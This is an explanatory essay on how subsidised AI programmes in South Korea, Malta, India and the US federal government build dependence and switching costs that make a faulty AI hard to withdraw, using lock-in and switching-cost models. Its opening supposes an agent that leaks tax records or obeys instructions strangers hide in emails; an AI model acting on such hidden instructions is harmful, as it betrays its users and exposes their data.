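# How subsidized AI adoption creates dependence that resists later withdrawal

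## What a subsidy, a switching cost and a withdrawal are

Subsidized AI adoption is the spread of AI services sold below their running cost or normal price because a government or a company covers the difference. Governments subsidize AI to widen access or build up a domestic industry, and companies do it to win customers early. For example, South Korea's free public AI service is due to open on 15 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

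Suppose a government pays for every resident to use an AI agent, and two years later a serious fault comes to light. Perhaps the agent leaks tax records or follows instructions that strangers hide in emails. The government may have full legal power to withdraw the agent and still find that it cannot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps both the authority and the physical means to switch a system off, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper names some things that would make stopping easier: independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work, and a tested changeover procedure. Whether the government can withdraw the agent therefore depends on how hard it is to stop using it, and on how much the subsidy added to that difficulty.

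### The vocabulary

A *subsidy* is any arrangement, public or private, by which users pay less than a service costs to provide or normally sells for. A bus ticket priced at half the cost of the ride is a subsidy, and so is a printer sold below cost by a maker who hopes to earn the money back on ink. International trade law uses the term more narrowly. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* covers only financial contributions by governments and public bodies, so it would not cover a free year of a chatbot from the company that makes it. The broad sense is more useful for studying withdrawal because people can build their work around a cheap service regardless of who funds the discount.

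A *switching cost* is what a user must give up (money, time, data, skill, disruption) to leave a product or practice already in use. Moving a bank account is the standard example. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. He includes the hours people spend learning a software package and the free flights an airline offers to frequent flyers. Switching costs also affect safety. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), they weaken a customer's ability to respond when monitoring reveals a problem, which gives the vendor less reason to fix it. Klemperer's cases all involve moving from one seller to another. The economics of rival sellers is much less informative about giving up a practice altogether, as when an office stops using AI for its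 letters.

*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and benefits. Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. According to the economic historian Puffert in *Path Dependence*, George Stephenson copied that width from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider spacing, but each new line had to connect with neighbouring track.

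*Lock-in* is a state in which users stay with an option they would not choose if they were starting again. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, but it is contested. As Puffert reports, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis cite studies that found the rival Dvorak layout at most six percent better, too little to justify retraining. They expect people to correct a costly mistake whenever the correction costs less than the mistake. If they are right, users would withdraw an AI agent that had a bad enough fault. Puffert replies that people in the real cases could not foresee how their options would turn out, so a choice may become difficult to reverse before anyone knows what it is worth. His reply applies well to an AI fault that surfaces two years after adoption.

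*Hysteresis* means that a behaviour continues after the condition that started it is removed, and stops only if conditions move further in the opposite direction. In 2001 the Brazilian government imposed a nine-month electricity-saving policy on millions of households. Costa and Gerard, in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimate that about half of the resulting cut in consumption lasted for at least twelve years after the policy ended. Firms show a similar pattern. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait until prices are well above cost before they invest, and then stay in business through long periods of operating losses. If AI adoption follows this pattern, some of the users a discount brought in will stay after it ends.

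*Dependence* is how much worse off a person or institution would be if the service stopped than they were before adopting it. For example, a driver who once knew the way across town may follow a satnav for five years and then get lost when the phone dies. Lock-in can occur without dependence, as when someone stays with a bank out of inertia but would lose nothing if it closed. A hospital may also depend heavily on electricity without being locked in, because it would choose electricity again tomorrow.

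### Why an agent may go deeper than a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions in a window. An *AI agent* is software, usually built on the same kind of language model, that also takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out in other programs.

An AI agent needs permissions to act for its user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a search engine stays outside the user's private accounts, whereas an authorised agent works inside them with authority delegated by the user, reading information, filling in forms and drafting messages. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and designs from the research literature, and found that they set and enforce permissions in widely varying ways. A user who changes agents may therefore have to work out again what the new one is allowed to access.

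Memory also creates a switching cost. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information between sessions, and *PromptPET* (2026) describes how agents increasingly turn it into a profile of the user's interests, goals and beliefs. According to *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), users who leave lose that profile and have to teach a new assistant their preferences from scratch, and the loss is psychological as well as practical once the memory holds intimate disclosures. But this switching cost is limited, because recent systems let users export their memory and import it elsewhere, as *PromptPET* also reports, and suppliers sometimes remove the memory feature themselves. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit, had to exclude Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

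Agents differ most clearly from chatbots in the software they connect to and the tasks users delegate to them. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) surveys several such products. Muse pursues continuing goals through connected applications and a browser that stays open, OpenAI's dots keep working between conversations, and Cue's makers envisage agents with their own email, phone, computer and wallet. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that the Korean agents are to handle reservations and payments by messenger, phone call and text message. Losing a chatbot ends a conversation, but losing one of these agents may leave a payment half made, and the user has to find out which errands were under way. The products do request the user's approval for consequential steps, which keeps people partly informed of what they have handed over.

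### Three things that might be withdrawn

A government AI agent that files tax returns could be withdrawn in three ways. In a *model withdrawal*, the supplier replaces the faulty version with an earlier or later one in the same app, with the same accounts. In a *supplier withdrawal*, the government ends that company's contract and moves everyone to a rival's agent. In a *technology withdrawal*, taxpayers and clerks go back to handling returns with forms, without AI. Any of these is a *rollback* if it happens after deployment because somebody discovered a problem.

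After a model withdrawal or supplier withdrawal, a business can switch to another model or another company's product, but switching takes work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that even when two models are equally capable, a business may have to adapt its prompts, guardrails and workflows to the new one. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which model performs better, and add-on training for one version can become less effective after an update. Organisations that use agents to write their software have more to redo. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) lists development processes, knowledge bases, tests, tools and staff competence among the things that come to fit one supplier's platform. She distinguishes this "software production lock-in" from the older ties of a system to its platform and of infrastructure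 to its provider, because the organisation depends on the supplier for its ability to make new software.

Withdrawing the technology may leave no substitute. People with older tools would have to replace the AI, but by then the clerks may have retired and the paper forms may be based on last decade's tax code.

The kind of withdrawal a government needs depends on the source of the fault. If one version of a model has a bug, replacing the model is enough. If a company mishandles data, the government has to change suppliers. But if every current language model shared a weakness, neither change would fix it, and the government would have to remove AI from the task. A country could be quite good at changing models and suppliers and still be unable to do that.

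### Where dependence might come from

Dependence may come from lost skill or from reorganised work and staffing. Both matter mainly for technology withdrawal, since a change of model or supplier leaves the assistance in place. In a 2025 study summarised in Communications of the ACM, endoscopists who routinely used AI in colonoscopies saw their detection rate for precancerous lesions without AI fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. This drop below the starting point is dependence in the strict sense, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes in the meantime. Reorganised work can create dependence even if current employees lose no skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn and so shrink the later supply of experts.

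Stored data and integrations mainly make it harder to change supplier. So do network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Klemperer's simple example is the telephone. He also describes an indirect effect, where developers write more software for a machine as more people own it. Similarly, if an AI agent had many users, more shops and public offices might connect to it, and a rival would start without those connections. Economists call the general pattern *increasing returns to adoption*.

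Habit could hinder any of the withdrawals, but evidence is mixed on whether temporary programmes create lasting habits. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, about the same Brazilian electricity episode, notes that field experiments on the question have reached different conclusions.

Political constituencies may also make a subsidy hard to withdraw. These include contractors who stand to lose revenue, officials who championed the programme, and voters who have come to see free access as a right. They might defend the programme even if each user could manage without it. There is little direct evidence of this for AI, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists governance arrangements, along with sunk costs and organisational routines, among the causes of lock-in in large technical systems.

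### Dependence or plain usefulness

People may also resist a withdrawal because the service is good. A clerk might answer 20 letters a day unaided, 30 with an AI agent, and only 17 after the agent is withdrawn. Of the 13 letters lost, ten are the benefit the agent provided and three are due to dependence. The clerk will complain about all 13, so complaints, petitions and even willingness to pay for the service's return cannot measure dependence without a record of performance before adoption.

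Market data have the same weakness. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures from May to September 2025 for OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers can send work to many different models. Closed models, which customers can use only on their suppliers' terms, handled roughly 80% of the text there at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), while open models cost $0.23 and reached some 90% of the performance. The paper reads the premium as payment for reliability, integration and the avoidance of migration costs. Reliability, though, is just a good product. And since changing models on OpenRouter takes relatively little effort, I would expect—

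on that marketplace at least—quality to explain more of the premium than lock-in does.

Dependence is not always a mistake. Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, find that for some tasks a person does best to use AI whenever it is available, while for others it is best to refuse it even when it is available. The right amount of use depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available.

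### Two expectations

*Position*, presented by Kim, Lee and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that "AI Lock-In" is already under way. They use the term to mean that excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable when the AI becomes unavailable or compromised. This is closer to dependence, as defined above, than to lock-in. They see it emerging in individuals, societies and nations, with effects ranging from fading personal skills to failures of national infrastructure, and they expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to make it much worse. They argue that safety research has concentrated on aligning models and regulating their social effects, and has neglected the risk in the reliance itself. They rely largely on detailed scenarios, which show how such a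 failure could unfold but not how likely it is.

One might instead expect little dependence, because software is easy to replace and suppliers compete. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more AI assistants. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that customers adopt better models quickly, even from suppliers with no earlier reputation at the frontier, and that popular applications run several models at once. Agents may make leaving easier still. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that they can work across services without waiting for the platforms to cooperate. Catalini and colleagues argue that most of what keeps a customer with a bank or a payroll system is the work of moving records and checking that they arrived. Because an agent can do all of that work, they argue, switching costs fall toward zero, and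 the remaining barriers would be context that nobody can export and counterparties who refuse to move.

Some of this evidence is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Using three chat assistants shows that a person can easily try another, but not that they could easily move an agent that holds passwords and pays bills. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a shared protocol for connecting tools lowers switching costs, while persistent memory makes export harder, so switching can become harder even as prices fall.

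The two camps also largely mean different things by withdrawal. Easy switching between suppliers is a reason to be confident that a faulty model or a careless company can be replaced. Kim and colleagues worry about having no AI to switch to, and a competitive market does nothing to preserve the skills people need to work without it. Catalini and colleagues expect both developments at once, with migration taking much less labour while the number of people who could check or replace the machines falls.

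## Subsidised AI programmes and what happened when introductory prices ended

The end of an introductory price is a good time to find out how dependent people have become on a service, but few AI programmes have reached that point. South Korea's programme has yet to open, the free subscriptions in Malta and India run for a fixed period, and the US government only began to replace its nominal prices in the autumn of 2026.

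### South Korea's "AI for All"

As of 5 December 2026, the Korean service is due to launch in ten days. Three teams are making final checks, led by the telephone and internet carriers SK Telecom and KT, and by Kakao, which owns the messenger KakaoTalk (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). In July, the trial version was planned for late September (Koh, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, 2026), but by September it had slipped to October. Plans and budgets are available to examine, but there is no record of public use yet.

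All 51 million South Korean residents are to get a general chatbot and a public-service agent, free and without usage limits, according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026). *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) lists the agent's tasks as issuing certificates, booking public facilities, recommending scholarships, and advising on welfare benefits and applying for them. SK Telecom plans to issue 83 kinds of certificate and remind people when a medical test is due again, according to *An 'AI Ladder' for the Whole Nation* (Kim Dong-won, 2026, in Korean).

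The companies are offering these services through channels people already use. SK Telecom's works by phone call and text message, Kakao's inside KakaoTalk and KT's on television as well, according to Kim Dong-won's *SKT by Phone, Kakao by KakaoTalk, KT by TV* (2026). The selection rules encouraged this. Of the 100 points for bidders' presentations, the ministry gave 50 to accessibility and the plan for winning users, and 30 to quality, stability and security combined. A service that needs no installation is easy to start using, and probably easy to stop using in the first week. It becomes harder to leave later, as people put more into it. KT, for instance, plans a memory feature that stores a consenting user's interests, schedule and unfinished tasks.

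The state pays in chips and in cash. For 2026 it is lending the three teams 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors. Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, break down the 2027 budget:

| Purpose | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Leasing about 2,000 B200 processors | 170 |
| Direct support, 10 for each team | 30 |
| Connecting agents that other companies develop | 50 |
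| Total | 250 |

That is roughly 4,900 won per resident. Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry has planned the same sum for every year through 2030, which would total a trillion won. The report cites a ministry document that a lawmaker obtained.

A ministry official told Han and Shin that from March 2027 the government will very likely redistribute the processors according to how much people use each service. Each team is aiming for five million monthly users by the end of 2026. Under that rule, a team that paused its agent to investigate a fault could lose computing capacity to its rivals, unless the ministry made an exception for safety pauses. The subsidy would then discourage suppliers from withdrawing a service, separately from any effect it had on users.

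### Can Korea afford "unlimited"?

The promise of unlimited use may not survive its own cost. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, worked out how many people 256 of the processors could serve. One B200 running a medium-sized model produces about 10,000 tokens per second. If each user asks four questions a day, an answer averages 500 tokens and demand at the busiest time is six times the daily average, then:

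(256 × 10,000 × 86,400) ÷ (6 × 4 × 500) ≈ 18.4 million daily users

On those assumptions, the 512 processors the government later settled on would serve about 37 million people, more than the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI.

But agents use many more tokens than short questions do. If an agent used 20,000 tokens a day for each user, ten times Nam's figure, the 512 processors would serve 3.7 million people a day, and the 2,000 planned for 2027 would serve about 14 million. Larger models would lower both numbers, and Nam notes that SK Telecom has built one with 500 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the model in the calculation. The teams could respond with smaller models, usage limits or charges for heavier work. Any of these would partly end the subsidy, and would first affect the people who had delegated the most errands to agents.

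Under the ministry's plan, basic functions are to stay free, but the companies may seek revenue elsewhere, including through charges, as agents grow more expensive, provided they do not undermine the public purpose. Kim and Han report that state support will shrink once the platforms have users and their own income. Choi (2026) reports in *Once the Market Runs, the Government Exits* that the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, similarly described the state's role as helping the market over a threshold and then stepping back. The state would withdraw its money but not the AI, and the plan works only if people keep using the service afterwards.

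Two weeks before the launch, the price was still in dispute. President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet on 1 December that people undervalue free things and should pay something even if they get it back, according to Choi's *Lee 'Opposed to Free'* (2026). He suggested giving residents coupons and letting the companies compete for them, arguing that a company with guaranteed operating funds has no reason to work hard. He also proposed a "data dividend", which AsiaOne describes as an economic benefit for people who share records of how they use the service. The next day, the science minister was still promising a free service.

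These proposals would affect withdrawal quite differently. A coupon that all three companies accept makes it easy to change supplier. A dividend that grows with use, as Lee seems to want, works more like an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. A person who stopped using AI altogether would lose income, which would not happen with a simple free service.

### Insurance against one withdrawal, exposure to another

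The Korean government is worried about being unable to leave a supplier. Only about 2 million of the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI pay for it. Most of the others use free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Koh's article mentions the risk that foreign companies will raise their fees or end the service. Kim Yong-beom likewise argued that a country that leaves the whole foundation of its AI to others is helpless if they cut off supply.

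A domestic service is a reasonable answer to that, because Koreans would have an alternative if a foreign supplier left or the government had to ban one. The programme's rules on models also help. At least half of the AI in each service must come from domestically developed models, and at least 30% of the use must go to models from other Korean companies. Each team therefore has to run a second company's model from the start, which should make it easier to remove a single faulty one.

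None of this prepares anyone to do without AI. The programme targets people who have not used AI before, such as older people who are uncomfortable with apps, and gives them an agent for dealing with the state, which they now do in other ways. It could easily reduce dependence on foreign suppliers while increasing dependence on AI assistance. That will depend partly on whether the old counters stay staffed and the old forms and websites stay available.

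Before the trial, the government planned security checks with the privacy regulator, the internet security agency and the AI safety institute. But Haggard writes that Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services. Without that capacity, officials could find and fix a security hole but miss a slow decline in the quality of welfare decisions until millions of people were using the agent.

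Politics may make it harder to admit a problem with the programme. Lee said that it must not fail, and Han and Shin quote the science minister calling it "a project we are determined to make a success". On the other hand, few Koreans may use the service, in which case it would create little dependence, whatever its budget. The minister rates the technology at almost 90% of the quality of some paid foreign services. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that the domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

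### Free subscriptions in Malta and India

Malta's programme, also called AI for All, gives people a year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription, after they complete a course in AI literacy. Requiring the course is sensible because it may teach people to check the answers they get. But by the time people receive the subscription, they have already spent some hours on the course, and part of what they learn is how to use one company's product.

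When the year ends, a Maltese user who gets no further help can pay the normal price, switch to the free version of ChatGPT or go elsewhere. The free version makes this a mild test of dependence, because someone who switches to it loses the better model and higher limits but keeps the same account and supplier. A fall in paid subscriptions would therefore be weak evidence of how many people could manage without AI.

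In India, the companies pay for the subsidies themselves. From late 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, and Google offered 18 free months of its AI Pro plan through the mobile carrier Jio. Their motive is plainer than a government's, because they give up revenue now in the hope of having paying customers later. The first of OpenAI's free years ran out in November 2026, and Google's free subscriptions start to expire in spring 2027.

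Because the Indian offers overlap, they can provide evidence that the Maltese one cannot. A person with a Jio phone could take both and, when OpenAI's free year ended, keep using Google's plan at no charge. If many people did so, their ties to ChatGPT were weak. This would not show that they could give up AI, since they would have moved from one free assistant to another.

### The US government's one-dollar AI

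The American case has gone furthest. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced introductory prices under a programme called OneGov. An agency could buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's AI for $1 and Google's for $0.47. The GSA also opened USAi, a platform where agencies could try several companies' models for free. Extensions kept some of the low prices in place past their original end dates, and new terms followed between September and November 2026.

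| Service | Introductory price | Terms by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Payment by consumption, to 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% discount on token use |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Introductory offer extended again |
| USAi | Free | No longer free |

The new pricing differs from the old in structure as well as amount. At $1 per agency, the bill was the same whether ten employees used the chatbot or ten thousand, so nobody had a financial reason to ask which uses were worthwhile. When agencies pay by consumption, every extra document costs something. An agency whose use of Claude would come to $100,000 at list price would pay $60,000 after a 40% discount, which is still a subsidized price but $59,999 more than before.

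An agency facing a price rise can reduce its bill without leaving the programme. It can stop using AI for trivial work, send simple requests to a cheaper model, or give access only to the staff who benefit most. These steps may also reduce dependence, because some employees go back to doing the work themselves. A price rise might therefore achieve part of what a planned withdrawal would, but the budget office would choose which uses to end and might keep the riskiest because they save the most money.

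The terms do not show how many agencies have cut their use, changed supplier or paid the higher price. The oldest terms are only about three months old, and a government agency may need longer to rewrite a budget or retrain its staff. The coming year should be more informative because the three suppliers' prices have diverged. If agencies move their work from OpenAI and Anthropic to Google, where the introductory offer continues, then switching suppliers is fairly easy for them and they care about the price. If they stay and pay the higher price, the reason will be harder to identify.

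An agency might keep an AI service after the introductory price ends because the service is worth the money, because staff have forgotten the old procedure, or because an official has built the next year's plan around it. A contract renewal looks the same in each case. Telling these reasons apart takes a record of the agency's work before adoption and another from a time when the AI is unavailable. A long interruption would be a better test than a short one, because some of any shortfall might come from first-day confusion.

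A decision not to renew is just as hard to interpret. The agency might have found the AI useless, preferred a rival or run out of money. It might also have had no choice, as when the Pentagon removed Claude for reasons unrelated to introductory prices.

Consumption billing at least produces better records. Monthly bills show how much an agency used the service and whether use fell when the price rose, while a $1 licence shows that the agency signed up and perhaps nothing more. If the GSA published the billing figures by agency and type of task, outsiders could see which work officials gave up first and which they kept at almost any price. It would make sense to prepare fallbacks first for the work they kept.

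### How easily customers change supplier

Evidence from the wider market suggests that many customers could change supplier. Most of the active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* already had at least two assistants, and *Demand for LLMs* found that customers take up better models quickly. Among consumers in Korea, about 21 million of the 23 million users pay nothing, so they could switch without cancelling a subscription or losing prepaid months.

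If an AI assistant or model is withdrawn, having a second one helps only if it can take over the first one's work, and it can't always do so. A company may send customer emails to one supplier and computer code to another, with neither set up to do the other's job.

Changes in market share can also mislead, because in a market growing as fast as AI, a leading supplier can lose a lot of share while keeping all its existing customers. If a supplier has 50 of a market's 100 customers and 50 new customers all choose rivals, its share falls from a half to a third even though no customer has left. Figures for total spending have the same problem, which can be avoided by following the same customers from year to year.

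Researchers can use surveys to ask buyers directly whether they switched, but who paid for the survey can matter. Menlo Ventures, which publishes estimates of suppliers' shares of the business market, is an investor in Anthropic. This gives it an interest in how the market looks, though it doesn't make its estimates wrong. Surveys of intentions are even weaker evidence. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that eight in ten subscribers were willing to use SK Telecom's new service, which had not yet opened to the public.

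Korea will soon provide a better test of how closely users are tied to foreign suppliers. From 15 December, users of foreign chatbots can try three domestic services that cost little or nothing and can reach government systems the foreign ones may not. If millions move their everyday questions to these services within a few months, the ties were weak. If they use the Korean agents only for certificates and keep ChatGPT for everything else, they will have added a second supplier while keeping the first, and withdrawing either service later would disrupt a different part of their lives.

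## Economic models of lock-in

If a million Koreans are still using a free AI agent two years after its launch, they may have stayed because it is good, or because an early discount gave it a lead that no rival could close. We can't tell which from the number of users. Economic models help identify how big the lead has to be and how long the discount has to last to cause lock-in, and how bad a fault can get before people leave.

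### Arthur's two technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) asked what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an outdated one and each improves as more people adopt it. The idea met resistance, and according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The final version came out in 1989 and has been cited over 13,000 times, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

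In the model, people arrive one at a time, whenever their old equipment wears out. Each must choose technology A or B and keep it for good. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Nobody can predict the order in which they arrive.

Suppose that getting the preferred technology is worth 10 to either type, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for the next person. If n(A) people already have A and n(B) people have B, the payoffs are:

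| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.5 × n(A) | 0.5 × n(B) |
| S-type | 0.5 × n(A) | 10 + 0.5 × n(B) |

An S-type chooses A when 0.5 × n(A) is greater than 10 + 0.5 × n(B), which happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters. Likewise, R-types choose B once B leads by more than 20. Until then each type chooses its favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Eventually one technology leads by more than 20, and every later newcomer chooses it. With these numbers, reaching that lead takes 441 arrivals on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

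With a subsidy of 6 for anyone who takes A, S-types need only another 4 to make up for their preference, so they choose A once it leads by more than 8. R-types choose B only if it leads by more than 32. If the subsidy lasts until the contest is over, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 79%.

Once the lead reaches 9, every newcomer picks A, but S-types do so only for the subsidy. The government therefore has to keep paying until the lead passes 20, which takes just 12 more adopters. If it stops at a lead of 15, S-types return to B, and each newcomer is again equally likely to choose A or B. The subsidy will still have had some effect, because A wins 86% of the time from a lead of 15.

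Reversing the result later is much more expensive. Once A leads by 100, a subsidy for B has to exceed 40 to attract S-types, who initially preferred B, and 60 to attract R-types. Arthur concludes that small subsidies won't bring back an excluded technology, while large ones may drive out the dominant technology instead of balancing the two. A government that clearly favours one technology does best to support it at the start.

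Not every technology improves with use. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In such cases competing technologies share the market, and a subsidy changes their shares without making one technology win the whole market. A free AI service with a fixed number of processors might behave this way for a while, because each extra user slows it down for everyone else. It would be closer to the worked example if extra users led more shops and public offices to connect to it. For an AI agent in its first months, then, the figure of 0.5 could be close to zero or negative.

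### A fault in the leading technology

Suppose A has a fault that reduces each new adopter's payoff by h. R-types still gain 10 from using the technology they prefer, plus 0.5 for every adopter by which A leads, so they choose B only if h exceeds 10 + 0.5 × lead. S-types, who prefer B by 10, choose B again once h exceeds 0.5 × lead − 10.

| A's lead when the fault appears | Harm that turns S-types to B | Harm that turns R-types to B |
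|---|---|---|
| 20 | Any | More than 20 |
| 40 | More than 10 | More than 30 |
| 100 | More than 40 | More than 60 |

A fault that would end A's dominance early on can leave it untouched later. An intermediate harm can make the outcome uncertain again. At a lead of 100 and a harm of 50, S-types choose B and R-types choose A, so the lead can rise or fall. If it falls below 80, R-types also choose B and A loses all its new business. If it rises above 120, S-types return to A. The two outcomes are equally likely, so A has an even chance of recovering the whole market despite harming each new adopter by 50.

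These thresholds keep rising only because each new adopter adds the same 0.5. Arthur notes that the benefits of experience may level off, in which case both technologies can survive. If the benefit stopped growing after 30 adopters, it would never exceed 15, and no lead could protect A from a harm above 25. For AI agents, whether the benefits level off matters more than the exact size of the subsidy. A supplier with 50 million users may have little advantage, in connections or experience, over one with five million.

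A more serious limitation for studying withdrawal is that adopters in the model never leave. "Abandoning" A means that newcomers stop choosing it. People who already have the faulty product keep it, no matter how harmful it is, yet a rollback has to get these people to stop using it.

Adopters also have to choose one technology or the other. If A and B are rival AI agents with the same fault, subtracting h from both payoffs changes nobody's choice. The model therefore fits supplier withdrawal better than technology withdrawal, unless B stands for doing the work without AI. In that case, B also has increasing returns, because a public office, for example, will keep a counter staffed only if enough people still use it.

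### A bargain first, a higher price later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economic theory of switching costs, which existing users face when they change suppliers. Klemperer contributed several of the main models. The simplest case in the survey has two identical firms, one customer and two periods, and the firms cannot promise a second-period price in advance.

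Say the service costs 10 to supply in each of two periods, and changing firms costs the customer 6. In the second period the rival can offer a price of 10, so the current supplier can charge just under 16 and still keep the customer. Both firms expect the winner of the first period to collect this extra 6 later, so they bid the first price down to 4, which is 6 below cost. In general, if the supply costs in the two periods are c₁ and c₂ and the switching cost is s, the first price is c₁ − s and the second is c₂ + s.

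Economists call the low opening price *penetration pricing*. In this example the customer pays 20 in total, the same as without a switching cost, and Farrell and Klemperer do not consider it predatory. The $1 prices of the US OneGov programme look like the first half of this pattern. But that equal total depends on firms competing hard for the customer at the start. If a government picks one supplier and pays the full cost of the first period itself, the supplier can collect the extra 6 later without having discounted the first period. The price pattern also distorts quantities, because customers who can choose how much to buy will buy too much at 4 and too little at 16.

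The model implies that a supplier can keep a product with a safety fault in use by discounting it, as long as the fault costs the customer less than switching would. Suppose a fault that costs the customer 4 is discovered in the second period. The customer would now leave at a price of 16, but would stay if the supplier cut the price to 12, which is still above cost. If the fault cost more than 6, the whole switching cost, the supplier would have to sell at a loss or lose the customer.

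Switching costs vary widely. Among the estimates that Farrell and Klemperer collect, Shy estimates that changing banks in Finland costs between 0 and 11% of the average account balance. Shum finds that American households behave as if changing their breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand, which suggests that such estimates include taste and habit as well as inconvenience. Greenstein studied a case closer to subsidized government AI and found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to their existing vendor, even after he allowed for other reasons why that vendor might suit them.

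Regulators can also lower these costs. Viard studied a rule change that let American businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. Switching became much cheaper, and the largest phone company cut its prices substantially.

### When an existing user leaves

The decision facing an existing user comes down to one inequality. Let v be how much better off the user is with the product than with the next best option, s the cost of leaving, and h the harm from the fault, all measured over the time for which the user expects to need the service. The user leaves only if:

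h > v + s

With v = 4 and s = 10, an existing user leaves only if the harm exceeds 14. Somebody who has not started has nothing to give up, and will stay away if the harm exceeds 4. Harms between 4 and 14 therefore deter new users but do not make existing ones leave. An official would see sign-ups stop while use held steady, and might conclude from the steady use that the harm was tolerable.

This is hysteresis, as in Dixit's account of firms that keep operating at a loss. Dixit attributes it partly to uncertainty. A firm that closes must pay the entry cost again if conditions improve, so it stays open longer than its current losses seem to justify. Similarly, a user who expects the supplier to repair an AI agent soon may tolerate a harm greater than 14, although users may also delay adopting the agent while they wait for better information.

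A subsidy can trap people who would never have paid the normal price. Suppose an agent is worth 2 less to somebody than it costs, so that v = −2. With a subsidy of 3, they join. When the subsidy ends, they would rather not have started, but leaving would cost 10 and save only 2. They therefore stay, and would tolerate up to 8 in additional harm. This is lock-in as defined earlier, and it can happen without any network effect if the user did not plan for the subsidy to end.

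A switching cost, however, is usually paid once, while benefits and harms build up every month. If the agent is worth 4 a month and the fault costs 6 a month, the user loses 2 a month by staying and would recover a one-off switching cost of 10 in five months. Anyone who needs the service for longer than that is better off leaving. One-off costs therefore do little to keep users with a service that has a lasting fault if those users look ahead, but do much more if they think mainly about this week's disruption.

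Both v and s depend on what the user would switch to. If the user would switch to a rival agent of similar quality, v is close to zero and s is the work of moving data and permissions. If the user would do the job unaided, v is the whole benefit of AI assistance and s includes relearning any lost skills. The same user might therefore change suppliers over a minor data leak but keep using AI after a serious one.

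The inequality also leaves out harm to other people. If an agent sends strangers' medical details to the wrong address, its user may have no private reason to stop using it. Regulators would have to act on that kind of harm even if switching cost nothing.

### Waiting for others to move

The discussion so far has treated each user as deciding alone, but two government departments that exchange files through the same agent may each find it useless to leave unless the other leaves too. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem as *excess inertia*, in which people stay with an old technology even though switching would benefit them as a group. They compared such people, as Farrell and Klemperer retell it, to horses tied together, none of which can wander off alone, and to penguins at the water's edge, each hoping another will dive in first to see if there are predators.

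A model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, in the same survey, shows how this can happen even when everybody agrees on the destination. Suppose the two departments have these payoffs per month:

| | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Both on the safer agent | 10 |
| Both on the faulty agent | 8 |
| Alone on the safer agent | 2 |
| Alone on the faulty agent | 5 |

Each department sets a date for its move, but computer projects rarely finish on time, so neither knows exactly when the other will move. The department that moves first drops from 8 a month to 2 until the other follows, losing 6 a month. Meanwhile, the other gets 5 a month instead of the 10 it would get by moving too, losing 5. At least one department has an even or better chance of being first. For each month it delays, that department can expect to avoid a loss of at least 3 (half of 6) and give up at most 2.5 (half of 5), so it postpones. This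 makes the other department more likely to be first, so it postpones too. Neither ever moves, although each would gain 2 a month if both did.

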